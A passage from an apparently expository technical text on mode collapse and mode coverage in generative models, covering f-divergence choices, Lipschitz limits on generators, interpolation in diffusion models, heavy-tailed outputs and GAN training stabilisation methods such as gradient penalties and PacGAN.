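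The Wasserstein distance penalizes each fault in the four-mode example according to how far the outputs have to move. If the modes are tight and 10 units apart, the narrow generator has to move a quarter of its output 10 units, which adds 2.5 to the distance. If the leaky generator's misplaced outputs are slightly corrupted versions of valid ones, each 0.1 units from the original, correcting them adds at most 0.025, a hundredth as much. Changing one digit in a document or one bond in a molecule can make an output invalid, but the Wasserstein distance gives such violations little weight unless the underlying measure of distance between outputs reflects validity.

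### When the generator cannot fit every mode

The effect of the loss is clearest when the generator has too little capacity to match the data. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) study such a case in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*. An expert driver passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half. The learner samples its steering from a fixed-width Gaussian, which has only one peak. Maximum likelihood puts that peak at the average of the expert's choices, so the learner drives into the obstacle.

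Suppose instead that the learner can choose between two policies. A one-sided policy always passes safely on the left. A two-sided policy uses both sides equally but hits the obstacle in a share b of attempts. Forward KL is lower for the two-sided policy whenever b is below 100%, because it is infinite for a policy that never passes on the right. Reverse KL is lower for the one-sided policy, at 0.693 nats, whenever b is above zero. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is lower for the two-sided policy when b is below 50%, because missing half the data and misplacing half the output give the same divergence.

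Ke and colleagues computed exact divergences for every available policy in two small problems, one with three actions and one on a three-by-three grid with an undesirable centre. In both, the policy that minimized reverse KL took a single route, while the policies that minimized forward KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence mixed the routes and could end up in the bad state. The Jensen-Shannon result depended on how random the policies were. The demonstrations in their larger simulated-robot tasks had only one mode, so those tasks did not test this choice. Dropping one of two safe routes does no harm to a driver, who needs only one, but a generator that supplies test cases for a driving system would leave out half of them.

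Li and Farnia proved a theorem about this behaviour. They first fitted one Gaussian to the mixture 0.75 N(0, 1) + 0.25 N(μ, 1), which has a large peak at 0 and a smaller one at μ. Maximum likelihood gives the fitted Gaussian the mean and variance of the whole mixture, which are 0.25μ and 1 + 0.1875μ². With μ = 10, the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is about 4.4. About 42% of its samples then fall more than 3 units from both peaks, where only 0.3% of the data lies.

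Under reverse KL, Jensen-Shannon and squared Hellinger, the centre of the fit moves towards 0 as the peaks separate. The Gaussian covers the large peak and misses the other quarter of the data, as the narrow generator does. Under total variation, the centre stays near the large peak but does not get closer as μ grows.

The theorem uses four conditions on f:

1. The ratio f(u)/u stays finite as u grows, so missing data has a limited cost.
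2. f is not a straight line from some point below u = 1 onwards, so even slight overproduction of an output adds to the cost.
3. From u = 0 to some point above 1, the curvature of f stays above a fixed positive level.
4. Over the same range, f is twice continuously differentiable and its curvature does not increase with u.

Li and Farnia call a divergence weakly mode-seeking if it meets the first two conditions, strongly mode-seeking if it meets the first three, and uniformly mode-seeking if it meets all four. They fit a model with one symmetric, single-peaked component to a mixture of such components. If the divergence is weakly mode-seeking, the distance from the centre of the best fit to the centre of some component is at most a fixed multiple of the components' largest standard deviation. If it is strongly mode-seeking, this distance divided by that standard deviation shrinks to zero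 as the components move apart. The result holds in any number of dimensions. Jensen-Shannon, reverse KL and the softened reverse KL are all uniformly mode-seeking, while forward KL and Pearson χ² fail the first condition.

Minimising a Wasserstein distance can place a model's outputs between modes. Suppose the data form three equally common, very tight clusters at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, and the generator can produce only one point. The average distance from a corner to the data is (0 + 1 + 1)/3, or 0.667. From the centre of the triangle it is 0.577, so the centre gives a lower Wasserstein-1 distance even though no data lie near it. Li and Farnia prove that in two or more dimensions, mixtures can be chosen so that the centre of the best single-peaked fit is arbitrarily far from every mode.

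### Does the divergence cause mode collapse?

The theorem gives only limited support to the common explanation that mode collapse occurs because GANs minimise a mode-seeking divergence. It covers both the original and the non-saturating loss, but its model has a single peak and could not represent several modes under any loss. It also assumes that p is known exactly and that training finds the global minimum.

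With enough capacity, a generator lowers a mode-seeking divergence by covering more modes. For eight equally common clusters, a generator that reproduces k of them has a reverse KL of log(8/k), which is 2.08 nats for one cluster, 0.13 for seven and zero for all eight. Metz and colleagues' GAN kept moving from cluster to cluster, which a generator at the minimum of any of these divergences would not do.

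Goodfellow rejected the divergence explanation on similar grounds in his 2016 tutorial. He observed that GANs often produce fewer modes than their capacity allows, whereas minimising reverse KL should lead a model to cover as many modes as it can represent. He added that GANs trained to minimise forward KL also tended to produce few modes, and concluded that the training procedure was the cause.

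Researchers disagreed at the time about whether Jensen-Shannon divergence was mode-seeking. *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) found that it behaved more like reverse KL when the model was too simple for the data. *Improved generator objectives for GANs* (Poole, Alemi and colleagues, 2016) fitted one Gaussian to a mixture of two and classed Jensen-Shannon with forward KL as more mode-covering. Shannon and colleagues called it neither mode-seeking nor mode-covering, because it tolerates large errors of both kinds.

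Much of this disagreement comes from the test cases. Nowozin and colleagues also fitted one Gaussian to a mixture. The best fit had a mean of 1.01 under forward KL, 1.58 under reverse KL and 1.31 under Jensen-Shannon, almost halfway between the other two. The theorem predicts a clear tendency for Jensen-Shannon only when the modes are far apart compared with their width.

Experiments with real GANs suggest that generator capacity matters a great deal. Li and Farnia trained generators with zero to three hidden layers on a ring of eight clusters and a grid of 25. With no hidden layers, the original GAN tended to capture only one cluster, and it captured more as they added layers. The WGANs covered every cluster at every depth but produced lower-quality samples.

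The loss can affect diversity even when the architecture stays the same. Poole and colleagues trained identical networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and changed only the generator's divergence. The most mode-seeking versions produced too many green and brown images. The mode-covering ones, including forward KL, gave more varied colours and classes with no visible loss of quality. They judged the samples by eye, so the comparison cannot show how many modes were missing. In toy experiments, *AdaGAN* (2017) found that the original loss seemed to preserve modes somewhat better than the non-saturating loss, which is consistent with the table.

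Nowozin and colleagues saw no such effect on 168,103 photographs of classrooms. GANs trained with the original objective, forward KL and squared Hellinger produced equally realistic samples, though they may still have differed in coverage. The paper notes that the learned distributions should differ only when the generator is not rich enough. Shannon and colleagues looked for dropped modes in a trained StyleGAN. These should appear as a group of real images that the discriminator scores as far more common in the data than in the output. They found no substantial group, but this test would miss dropped modes if the discriminator had not learned to recognise the missing images.

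The divergence therefore explains which modes a generator drops when it cannot represent them all, but not why a generator with enough capacity would collapse. Nobody can say in advance how much capacity a large collection of photographs requires.

### Finite data and the discriminator's limits

These results all treat p as known, but training uses a finite set of examples. Li and Malik (2018) point out in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* that the Jensen-Shannon divergence between a finite set of examples and any continuous distribution is log 2, its maximum, however good the generator is. Reverse KL is undefined here. Likelihood training still works, because a low density at any training example lowers the likelihood, but it doesn't penalize a model for missing rare cases that are absent from the training set.

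An exact mode-seeking fit to finite data would also be undesirable. Each training example would be a tight, well-separated mode, and Li and Farnia note that the best single-peaked model would return one of those examples. That output is prohibited when the data are private.

Real GANs avoid this extreme because their discriminators cannot separate every training example from its surroundings. What the generator learns therefore depends partly on how sharply the discriminator can distinguish nearby outputs. If the discriminator of an original GAN has a limited slope, the ideal loss becomes a hybrid of the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Wasserstein distance. Li and Farnia varied this limit by setting the spectral norm of each layer, which is the maximum factor by which the layer can stretch its input. With the same loss formula, the generator spread over all the clusters when the norm was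 1 but concentrated on some of them when it was 4.

Samples from models trained on CIFAR-10 were scored for diversity and sharpness with a pretrained classifier. Diversity is higher when the classifier's predictions are spread evenly over many classes, and sharpness is higher when it assigns most of the probability for each image to one class.

| Model | Sharpness | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | 0.75 | 9.23 |
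| Original GAN with limited slope | 0.73 | 9.61 |
| WGAN with weight clipping | 0.49 | 9.72 |
| WGAN with gradient penalty | 0.66 | 9.70 |

Limiting the slope recovered most of the WGANs' advantage in diversity with little loss of sharpness. Neither score measures coverage within a class, and neither measures the violation rate, because a classifier can be confident about an invalid image.

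## Choosing the generator: why a connected input space puts samples between modes

Even with the best loss, an ordinary generator cannot exactly reproduce data that fall into separate modes, because it is a continuous function of a connected latent space. The function is continuous, as the usual neural network layers are, so its output never jumps when the latent input changes gradually. The space is connected in the sense that a path within it joins any two latent inputs. The generator therefore has to put some samples between the modes or leave modes out.

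### Why the output cannot jump

Suppose the data lie in two regions, A and B, with a gap between them, and the generator G reaches both.

1. Pick one latent input whose output lies in A and another whose output lies in B.
2. Move in a straight line from the first to the second. Every point on the line is a possible latent input, and the output follows an unbroken path from A to B.
3. The path has to leave A before it enters B, so some point on the line gives an output that lies in neither.
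4. That output is some distance from both regions. A small enough change to the latent input therefore keeps the output outside them, so a whole ball of latent inputs maps outside the data.
5. A Gaussian gives every ball a positive probability, so the generator produces such outputs with positive probability.

*Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (Luzi, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2020) proves this for any number of separate regions, provided they are some distance apart. Without this gap, the result can fail. For example, the positive and negative numbers meet at zero, and a generator that returns its Gaussian input unchanged covers both without error. The result holds for any loss, network size or amount of training data, and also applies to variational autoencoders.

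The proof shows only that the probability is above zero, so it could still be one in a billion. A useful lower bound requires a limit on how fast the generator's output can change as its input changes.

### The minimum share of samples in the gap

Let L be the generator's Lipschitz constant, so that moving the latent input by a distance d moves the output by at most Ld. Developers often restrict L to stabilise training. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, name the image generators BigGAN and StyleGAN2 as examples.

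To cross a gap of width D, the latent input has to move at least D/L. The latent inputs for A and those for B are therefore separated by a strip at least D/L thick, and everything in the strip maps into the gap. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives the least probability that the strip can hold. Of all latent regions with probability a, the one that gains least when it expands by a fixed distance is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. If the generator puts a share a of its samples in mode A, then

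share in the gap ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + D/L) − a.

Salmona and colleagues prove a general form of this bound, which does not depend on the number of latent dimensions.

If the gap is 4 wide and the steepness limit is 20, the strip of inputs that map into the gap is 0.2 thick. With two equal modes, the strip runs from −0.1 to 0.1, where the Gaussian is densest. It lies further out when the modes are unequal, where the Gaussian is less dense.

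| Generator | First mode | Second mode | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal modes | 46.0% | 46.0% | 8.0% |
| Middle of the strip splits the latent probability 90 to 10 | 88.1% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Second mode dropped | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If the two modes must keep a ratio of exactly nine to one, 3.9% of samples fall in the gap. For equal modes, the minimum share is roughly 0.4 × D/L, so reducing it to 0.1% would require a steepness of about 1,600.

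The same constraint produces both invalid samples and mode dropping, and the loss affects which occurs. For example, one generator might keep both modes in a nine-to-one ratio and put 3.9% of its samples in the gap, while another drops the small mode. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.014 nats for the first and 0.036 for the second, so the ideal original GAN keeps the small mode. The softened reverse KL, which the non-saturating loss targets, is infinite for the first generator. Minimising it therefore favours dropping the small mode, and would favour dropping one mode even if the two were equal in size.

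The rarer a mode is, the more samples fall in the gap for each sample in the mode. At the same width and steepness, keeping a mode that makes up 1 in 2,000 of the data puts about as many samples in the gap as in the mode itself. Jensen-Shannon divergence penalizes missing a mode and putting samples in the gap equally, so it too is lower when the generator drops modes rarer than that.

Adding modes raises the minimum share of samples that fall between them. If we widen the latent region of each mode by D/(2L), which is 0.1 here, the widened regions still cannot overlap. With M equally common modes, each widened region therefore holds at most 1/M of the latent probability, and before widening it held at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(1/M) − 0.1). The gaps then receive at least 16% of the samples with ten modes and 29% with a thousand. *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues, 2020)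 proves that precision, the share of samples that fall where data can occur, goes to zero as the number of equally common modes grows, if the generator keeps covering them at a fixed steepness.

### What trained generators do

Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh (2018), in *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a Wasserstein GAN on 20,000 photographs of faces and 20,000 of bedrooms. It produced faces, bedrooms and images that combined the two. On data from four separate line segments in the plane, the same kind of GAN learned a connected shape that included all four. In each of five runs, this shape avoided the centre, which kept the region between the segments small. They argue that a generator can shrink this region further by leaving out some segments, which would make mode dropping another consequence of the generator's connected output.

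Salmona and colleagues measured the steepness. They drew 50,000 numbers from two equal Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centred at −m and m, and trained a GAN, a variational autoencoder and a diffusion model on them. To fit the data exactly, the GAN and the autoencoder would each need a steepness of at least exp(m²/2), which is about 3,000 at m = 4 and 5 × 10²¹ at m = 10. As m grew, the steepness of both networks fell far short of this bound. At m = 10 the autoencoder put many samples between the modes. The GAN's generator was much steeper and put few samples there, but it lost parts of the modes. For both networks, the probability in the middle was close to the theoretical minimum for their steepness.

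They then limited the GAN's steepness. When spectral normalisation held the steepness below 1, the generator concentrated on one of the two modes. With steepness targets of 5, 15 and 25, the generator began to produce both modes as the target rose, but training also became more prone to collapse, so allowing a steeper generator is an unreliable remedy.

How much this matters for photographs is uncertain. Salmona and colleagues call it an open question whether natural images form well-separated modes. They suggest that GANs may do well on faces because face photographs do not form such modes.

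### Discrete inputs and several generators

A generator can avoid putting samples between modes if part of its input is discrete. It might first draw a label, such as "face" or "bedroom", and then a Gaussian vector. No continuous path connects the two labels, so the output can jump from one mode to the other regardless of how steep the generator is. Using a separate network for each label has the same effect.

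A mixture of Gaussians as the latent distribution comes close to this. Each Gaussian has some density everywhere, so the latent space is still connected, but little probability lies between distant components. If two equal components with standard deviation 1 have centres 6 units apart, the strip in the example above holds 0.09% of the samples instead of 8%.

Khayatkhoei and colleagues used several generators and trained another network to identify which generator made each sample. Rewarding the generators for being distinguishable pushes them towards different modes, but it is hard to choose how many to use and how often to use each. If there are too few, one generator has to bridge several modes, and if there are too many, several have to share a mode and leave parts of it uncovered in order to stay distinguishable. Using the generators equally also gives the wrong proportions when some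 modes are rarer than others.

They solved this by learning how often to use each generator from the share of real data that the extra network assigned to it. Redundant generators then fell out of use. On faces and bedrooms, the Fréchet Inception distance was 8.30 for a single generator, 7.96 for five used equally and 7.67 for five with learned frequencies. On handwritten digits, a single generator matched the class proportions better than twenty used equally, but learned frequencies gave the best match.

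Tanielian and colleagues compared the two approaches on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The table gives estimates of precision and recall (another name for coverage) in per cent.

| Model | Digits: precision | Digits: recall | Clothing: precision | Clothing: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single generator | 91.2 | 93.7 | 86.3 | 88.2 |
| Gaussian mixture as latent input | 89.0 | 93.6 | 88.5 | 85.3 |
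| Several generators | 93.4 | 92.3 | 87.4 | 88.1 |

Precision rose by at most 2.2 points, and recall fell slightly in every case. Tanielian and colleagues instead propose discarding generated samples that come from regions of the latent space where the generator's output changes fastest.

With class labels, the number of components is known. Luzi and colleagues trained one Wasserstein GAN for each of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and this ensemble outperformed a single GAN. Because the ensemble had ten times as many parameters, they also built a smaller one with 3.12 million generator parameters, compared with 3.48 million in the single GAN. The smaller ensemble still outperformed the single GAN. Encouraging its members to share some parameters improved it further, but stronger sharing made it worse.

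They also prove that a conditional GAN, which receives the class label as an extra input, is equivalent to an ensemble whose members share everything except the biases in the first layer. In their tests, these separate biases gave little benefit, and a conditional GAN performed about as well as one without labels.

Labels help only with the modes they distinguish. Tanielian and colleagues still found spurious samples in BigGAN, which generates images by ImageNet class, within varied classes such as "bubble". A rare case without its own label is still subject to the same limit. At the other extreme, giving every training image its own component would make it easy for the generator to memorise the data.

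### Diffusion and flow models

In Salmona and colleagues' experiments, the diffusion model reproduced both Gaussians without visible samples between them, though on image data it got the proportions of the modes wrong. For the Gaussians, its network was much less steep than the GAN's. But a diffusion model applies its network many times, and the steepness of successive steps can multiply. A hundred steps with a steepness of 1.1 each can reach a combined steepness of nearly 14,000. Most versions also add fresh noise at each step.

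*Morphological Flow Matching* (2026) extends the connectedness argument to flow matching, in which a network learns a velocity field that carries noise to data. If the field has limited steepness, the flow is a continuous map, so in principle it cannot split a Gaussian into separate pieces.

In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) found that diffusion models can also produce samples between modes. They trained a model on 50,000 numbers from three narrow Gaussians centred at 1, 2 and 3, then drew 100 million samples. Some fell between neighbouring modes, where there was no training data. Training on more data reduced the number of these samples. With a grid of 25 clusters, the samples that fell outside the clusters appeared only between nearest neighbours.

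Diffusion models can produce samples between modes because of how they learn the score, the gradient of the log-density, which they use to remove noise. The true score changes abruptly between two modes, but the network learns a smoother version. When Aithal and colleagues used the true score instead of the network's, no samples fell between the modes.

Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, give a lower bound on the density at a distance δ from the data:

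density ≥ C · exp(−Sδ − Kδ²/2)

Here C is the lowest density at the edge of the data, S is the largest size of the learned score and K limits how quickly the score can change. The bound holds because limiting the gradient of a log-density limits how fast it can fall. The bound shrinks rapidly with distance, and Aithal and colleagues found fewer samples between modes after moving the modes apart. In a GAN with a fixed steepness, a wider gap between modes needs a thicker strip of latent space, so more samples fall between them.

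The rate of samples between modes can be too low to see in a histogram. In Bhosale and colleagues' test on three Gaussians, about 1 sample in 19,000 fell outside the data. The rate can be high with structured images. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on pictures that contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, and about 5% of the generated pictures repeated a shape. Their model of human hands, trained on 5,000 photographs, produced some hands with missing or extra fingers. They attribute both errors to interpolation, which for the shapes took place in the network's internal representation rather than between pixel values.

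Penalising an overly smooth score during training reduces these errors. Bhosale and colleagues cut the share of invalid samples from 22.4% to 2.3% for images of four playing cards, but only from 71% to 56% for chess positions. Other remedies change the sampling. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) steers samples away from the regions between modes. Bhosale and colleagues list its ImageNet precision as 0.75 and its recall as 0.23, compared with 0.68 and 0.51 for their own method, and they interpret the low recall as mode collapse. Diffusion models therefore also face a trade-off between avoiding invalid samples and covering all modes.

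Removing all interpolation might also remove useful variety. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, shows in simple settings that a smoothed score produces new points between training examples, and suggests that this is one way diffusion models create new data. Smoothing produces these points whether or not they are valid.

A model can avoid putting samples between modes by choosing among discrete options, as an autoregressive model does when it draws each word from a list. In *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows*, Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026) tested a mixture density network, which outputs the weights, centres and widths of several Gaussians and learns by maximum likelihood. The network had to infer an unknown quantity from a measurement that several values could explain. Flow matching left bridges of probability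 between the possible answers even with 10,000 training examples, while the mixture avoided them. However, the developer has to choose the number of Gaussians, and Guilhoto and colleagues say that scaling such mixtures to large, unstructured outputs remains an open challenge.

### Heavy tails

Limited steepness also prevents a generator from producing extreme values often enough. Consider one number in its output, such as a financial loss. At least half the latent probability gives values at or below the median. To exceed the median by t, the latent input has to lie at least t/L away from that region, and by the isoperimetric inequality,

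P(output > median + t) ≤ 1 − Φ(t/L).

With L = 20, the output exceeds its median by more than 100 at most once in 3.5 million samples. Under the standard Cauchy distribution, a common example of a heavy tail, this happens once in 314 samples. A steeper generator moves the shortfall to larger values but cannot remove it, because a Gaussian tail eventually falls faster than any power of t.

Huster, Cohen and colleagues (2021) prove in *Pareto GAN* that if a piecewise-linear network, such as one with ReLU activations, has Gaussian input, its output has Gaussian tails wherever it is unbounded. If the input is bounded, so is the output. When they trained a GAN with uniform input on a mixture of two Cauchy distributions, every sample they drew lay between −15 and 15. Applying an exponential to the output gives heavier, lognormal tails, but these still fall off faster than a power law.

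Their remedy is to draw the latent input from a heavy-tailed distribution whose tail matches an estimate from the data. The loss also has to change, because the Wasserstein distance between sufficiently heavy-tailed distributions can be infinite. They keep the loss finite by replacing the ordinary distance between samples with a root of that distance. They tested the method on four datasets, training on less than 10% of each and comparing the tails with held-out data. On the times between keystrokes, the tail error was 59.5 with Gaussian input, 41.0 with lognormal output and 21.1 with their method. On Wikipedia page views, it was 8.6, 9.5 and 4.5 respectively.

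Pixel values are bounded, so this limit matters less for images than for quantities such as losses or floods, where the rarest values can do the most harm. The remedy also depends on a good estimate of the tail, because the generator's tail follows that of its input. An error in the estimate carries over to the predicted frequency of extreme events, and the training data contain few such events with which to correct it.

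## Training the two networks without losing modes

A generator with the capacity to cover every mode can still lose modes in training, because each network learns against another network that keeps changing. An ordinary training loss falls as the model improves, but a GAN's losses need not. Early in training, the discriminator recognises almost every generated image, so its loss is low. At the ideal end point, it scores every image 0.5, and its average log-loss is much higher, at log 2 (about 0.693). Developers therefore have to check the generated samples as well as the training logs.

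### How training fails and what the logs show

Vanishing gradients can stop the generator from learning even with the non-saturating loss. That loss keeps the gradient with respect to the discriminator's score large, but the generator's update also depends on how the score changes with the image. If the score is flat around the generated images, the update is close to zero. When this happens, the discriminator's loss stays near zero, the generator's gradient shrinks, and the generator keeps producing the same poor images from a fixed set of latent inputs. *Genome-to-Image Translation* (2026), which generates images of bacterial colonies from genomes, cites this risk as one reason for choosing a Wasserstein loss.

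When training oscillates, both losses rise and fall repeatedly without settling. The samples may hover around the right distribution or move from one mode to another, as they did on the ring of eight clusters. Metz and colleagues saw the same cycling in a GAN that drew handwritten digits one column at a time. Its samples moved through a series of digit-like blobs. The losses can look alike whether the samples hover or move between modes, so a developer has to save samples at intervals and count the modes in each set.

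GAN training that has been going well can still collapse late in the run. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, trained the BigGAN models on ImageNet. Training remained stable for a million iterations with batches of up to 1,024 images, but collapsed after roughly 150,000 to 300,000 iterations with wider networks and batches of 2,048. The larger models still gave better images, so Brock and colleagues used versions saved just before the collapse.

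"Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis" reports two warning signs of training collapse. In some generator layers, usually including the first, the largest singular value of the weight matrix (its spectral norm) grew throughout training and exploded at the collapse. The discriminator's loss drifted towards zero and then jumped. Capping the singular values did not prevent the collapse, so their growth cannot be the whole cause. The discriminator had also memorised its training data. It classified more than 98% of the training images correctly but only 50–55% of real images it had not seen.

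### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduce oscillation to an example with two parameters, one for each network. The data consist of the single number 0. The generator always outputs the number θ, and the discriminator gives an output x the raw score ψx. Writing σ for the logistic function, the original objective becomes

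V = log ½ + log(1 − σ(ψθ)).

The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0, where the generator is correct and the discriminator is flat. Near it, σ(ψθ) is about ½, so one simultaneous step with learning rate h is approximately

θ ← θ + (h/2)ψ, ψ ← ψ − (h/2)θ.

Suppose the generator starts at θ = 1 and the discriminator at ψ = 0. The discriminator learns a negative slope, which gives higher scores to smaller numbers, so the generator moves left. When the generator reaches the data at 0, the slope is at its steepest, so the generator overshoots. The discriminator then reverses its slope, and the same thing happens from the other side.

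The matrix of this system has rows (0, ½) and (−½, 0), and its eigenvalues are ±i/2. Because their real part is zero, the parameters rotate around the equilibrium. They would move towards it if the real part were negative. With infinitely small steps, θ² + ψ² stays constant.

Steps of finite size move the parameters away from the equilibrium. Each step is at a right angle to the line from the equilibrium to the current point, so by Pythagoras's theorem it multiplies the distance by √(1 + h²/4). At a learning rate of h = 0.1, this factor is 1.00125, and after 1,000 steps the parameters have circled the equilibrium about eight times and are 3.5 times as far from it as when they started. A lower learning rate slows the spiral but does not reverse it.

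Training usually updates the networks in turn rather than simultaneously. In the same approximation, the distance then neither steadily grows nor steadily shrinks unless the learning rate is very large, and Mescheder and colleagues observed stable cycles. Extra discriminator updates change the speed of rotation but do not make training converge. Training with the non-saturating loss converges in the limit of infinitely small steps, but extremely slowly.

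### Zero-centred gradient penalties

When the generator is exactly right, V does not depend on ψ, so nothing pushes the discriminator to become flat. A zero-centred gradient penalty adds that push by charging the discriminator for any slope. There are two common versions:

R₁ = (γ/2) E[‖∇D(x)‖²] over real data,

R₂ = (γ/2) E[‖∇D(x)‖²] over generated data.

D stands for the raw score here, and γ sets the strength. In the Dirac-GAN both penalties equal γψ²/2, and the eigenvalues become

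λ = −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − ¼).

The real part is negative for every positive γ, so training converges if the learning rate is small enough. At h = 0.1, γ must exceed 0.025 to outweigh the growth caused by finite steps. After 1,000 steps with γ = 0.1, the distance shrinks to about 2% of its starting value. With γ = 1, there is no rotation and the distance becomes negligible. With γ = 10, about 8% of the distance remains because the discriminator is so flat that the generator hardly moves.

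Real images raise the same problem because they occupy a thin surface in the space of pixel values. A discriminator's score can change steeply in directions that lead off this surface while staying the same on every real image, and these slopes push a correct generator away from the data. If the data instead fill the space around them, GAN training can converge locally without a penalty.

The Wasserstein GAN does not solve this. In the Dirac-GAN, its optimal critic has a slope of −1 when the generator is on one side of the data point at 0 and +1 when it is on the other, so the slope would have to jump whenever the generator crosses 0. A fixed number of critic updates per generator update cannot produce that jump.

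Mescheder and colleagues prove that general GANs trained with an R₁ or R₂ penalty converge locally, meaning from a starting point close enough to the equilibrium. In their image experiments, GANs without a penalty soon collapsed on ImageNet and on high-resolution faces, while those with R₁ trained stably.

Stabilizing training can lower the Inception score, a classifier-based measure of image quality and variety. On BigGAN, R₁ with γ = 10 prevented the late collapse but lowered the score by 45%. The weakest setting that still prevented sudden collapse, γ = 1, lowered it by 20%.

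### What a discriminator of limited size can enforce

Even training that converges may leave the generator with too few distinct outputs. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, prove that a discriminator with p parameters cannot distinguish the data distribution from some set of roughly p/ε² images, where ε is the advantage it can gain. The argument runs as follows:

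1. Take one discriminator and draw m images from the data. Its average score on these images is within ε of its average over the whole distribution, except with a probability that falls exponentially in mε².
2. A network with p parameters can represent only a limited number of meaningfully different discriminators. The logarithm of that number is roughly proportional to p.
3. Once m exceeds about p/ε², apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the chances of failure for all these discriminators add up to less than 1. A single set of m images therefore works against every one of them.

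A generator that returned only those images would give the discriminator almost no training signal. This result holds for both the original and the Wasserstein objective. More training data does not help, because the discriminator's size sets the limit.

For a discriminator with a million parameters and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 100 million images, more than most training sets contain. That many images are enough to fool the discriminator, but fewer may also be enough. The theorem therefore does not explain why a GAN would produce only a few dozen modes. Arora and Zhang later used a test based on the birthday problem and found low diversity in trained GANs.

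*On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) shows that a richer class of discriminators can tell more distributions apart but generalises less well from limited data. *Distribution Approximation and Statistical Estimation Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) describes later work on special cases in which fooling the discriminators implies a small Wasserstein distance. These cases require a generator that can match the data exactly.

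### Earlier remedies

Unrolling changes the generator's update to account for how the discriminator will respond. The algorithm simulates K future discriminator updates, evaluates the generator against the resulting discriminator, and backpropagates through all K updates to compute the gradient. If the generator moves all its samples to one point, the simulated discriminator learns to reject that point, so the move does less to reduce the generator's loss. Training the discriminator more often does not have this effect, because the gradient does not account for how the discriminator would respond.

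With ten unrolling steps, Metz and colleagues' generator soon spread over the whole ring. They also tested unrolling on StackedMNIST, a dataset with 1,000 combinations of three handwritten digits. Ten steps raised the number of modes the generator covered from 31 to 327 when the discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size, and from 628 to 817 when it was half the size. Each generator update takes more computation as the number of unrolling steps grows.

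Minibatch methods let the discriminator compare samples with one another, so it can detect a collapsed generator from a batch of near-copies even when each image looks real. Minibatch discrimination gives the discriminator a learned measure of how similar each sample is to the rest of its batch. StyleGAN uses a simpler version that adds the standard deviation of features across the batch. Huang and colleagues note that this version raised the number of StackedMNIST modes covered only from 857 to 881 in the progressive GAN where it was first tested.

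*PacGAN* packs m samples, all real or all generated, into one input that the discriminator classifies as a whole. Suppose one generator omits 20% of the data, and another makes half the data 40% too common and the other half 40% too rare. Both have a total variation distance of 0.2 from the data. For pairs of samples, the distance rises to 0.36 for the generator with missing data but only to 0.24 for the one with wrong proportions, so packing makes missing data easier to detect than wrong proportions. The distance also rises from 0.2 to 0.36 for a generator that puts 20% of its output outside the data. Packing therefore also strengthens the signal against invalid outputs that are absent from the data.

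The table gives the average number of modes found. The StackedMNIST columns refer to three set-ups with different discriminators. The figures come from *PacGAN*, except the ring count for unrolling, which comes from *Mode Penalty Generative Adversarial Network with adapted Auto-encoder* (2020).

| Method | Ring (of 8) | StackedMNIST, large discriminator | Half the generator's size | A quarter of its size |
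|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GAN | 6.3 | 79 | 488 | 79 |
| Unrolled GAN (ten steps in the last two columns) | 8.0 | 49 | 817 | 327 |
| Minibatch discrimination | 4.3 | 25 | 837 | 264 |
| PacGAN, two samples | 7.9 | 1,000 | 841 | 485 |
| PacGAN, four samples | 7.8 | 1,000 | 820 | 667 |

The counts are comparable only within a column. The standard GAN found 79 modes with a discriminator of 4.3 million parameters but 488 with one of about 2,000 parameters, because the rest of the architecture and the training schedule also differed. In the last two columns, where the set-ups are similar, every method found more modes with the larger discriminator.

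WGAN with gradient penalty (WGAN-GP) tries to keep the critic's slope close to 1. It draws points x̃ on straight lines between real and generated images and adds

λ E[(‖∇D(x̃)‖ − 1)²]

to the critic's loss. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) describes this as a soft constraint, because training controls the slope only at the points it samples. The results again depend on the set-up. With small networks, *PacGAN* found 314 StackedMNIST modes using this loss and 928 after packing two samples, while Huang and colleagues list 959 for WGAN-GP without packing. Since the penalty keeps a slope in place even when the generator is right, it does not cure the oscillation in the Dirac-GAN.

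Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix in the discriminator by its spectral norm, so that the norm becomes 1. In Li and Farnia's toy experiments, a limit of this kind on the discriminator led the generator to produce samples from all the clusters. In *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*, Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020) found that spectral normalisation lowered the original GAN's Fréchet Inception distance on CIFAR-10 from 49.1 to 28.1. BigGAN used it in both networks but still collapsed late in training.

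### The paired loss in R3GAN

R3GAN, the model that Huang and colleagues built, combines a loss that compares real and generated images in pairs with both zero-centred penalties. The "relativistic" paired loss, which Jolicoeur-Martineau had proposed earlier, is

V = E[log σ(s(x) − s(G(z)))],

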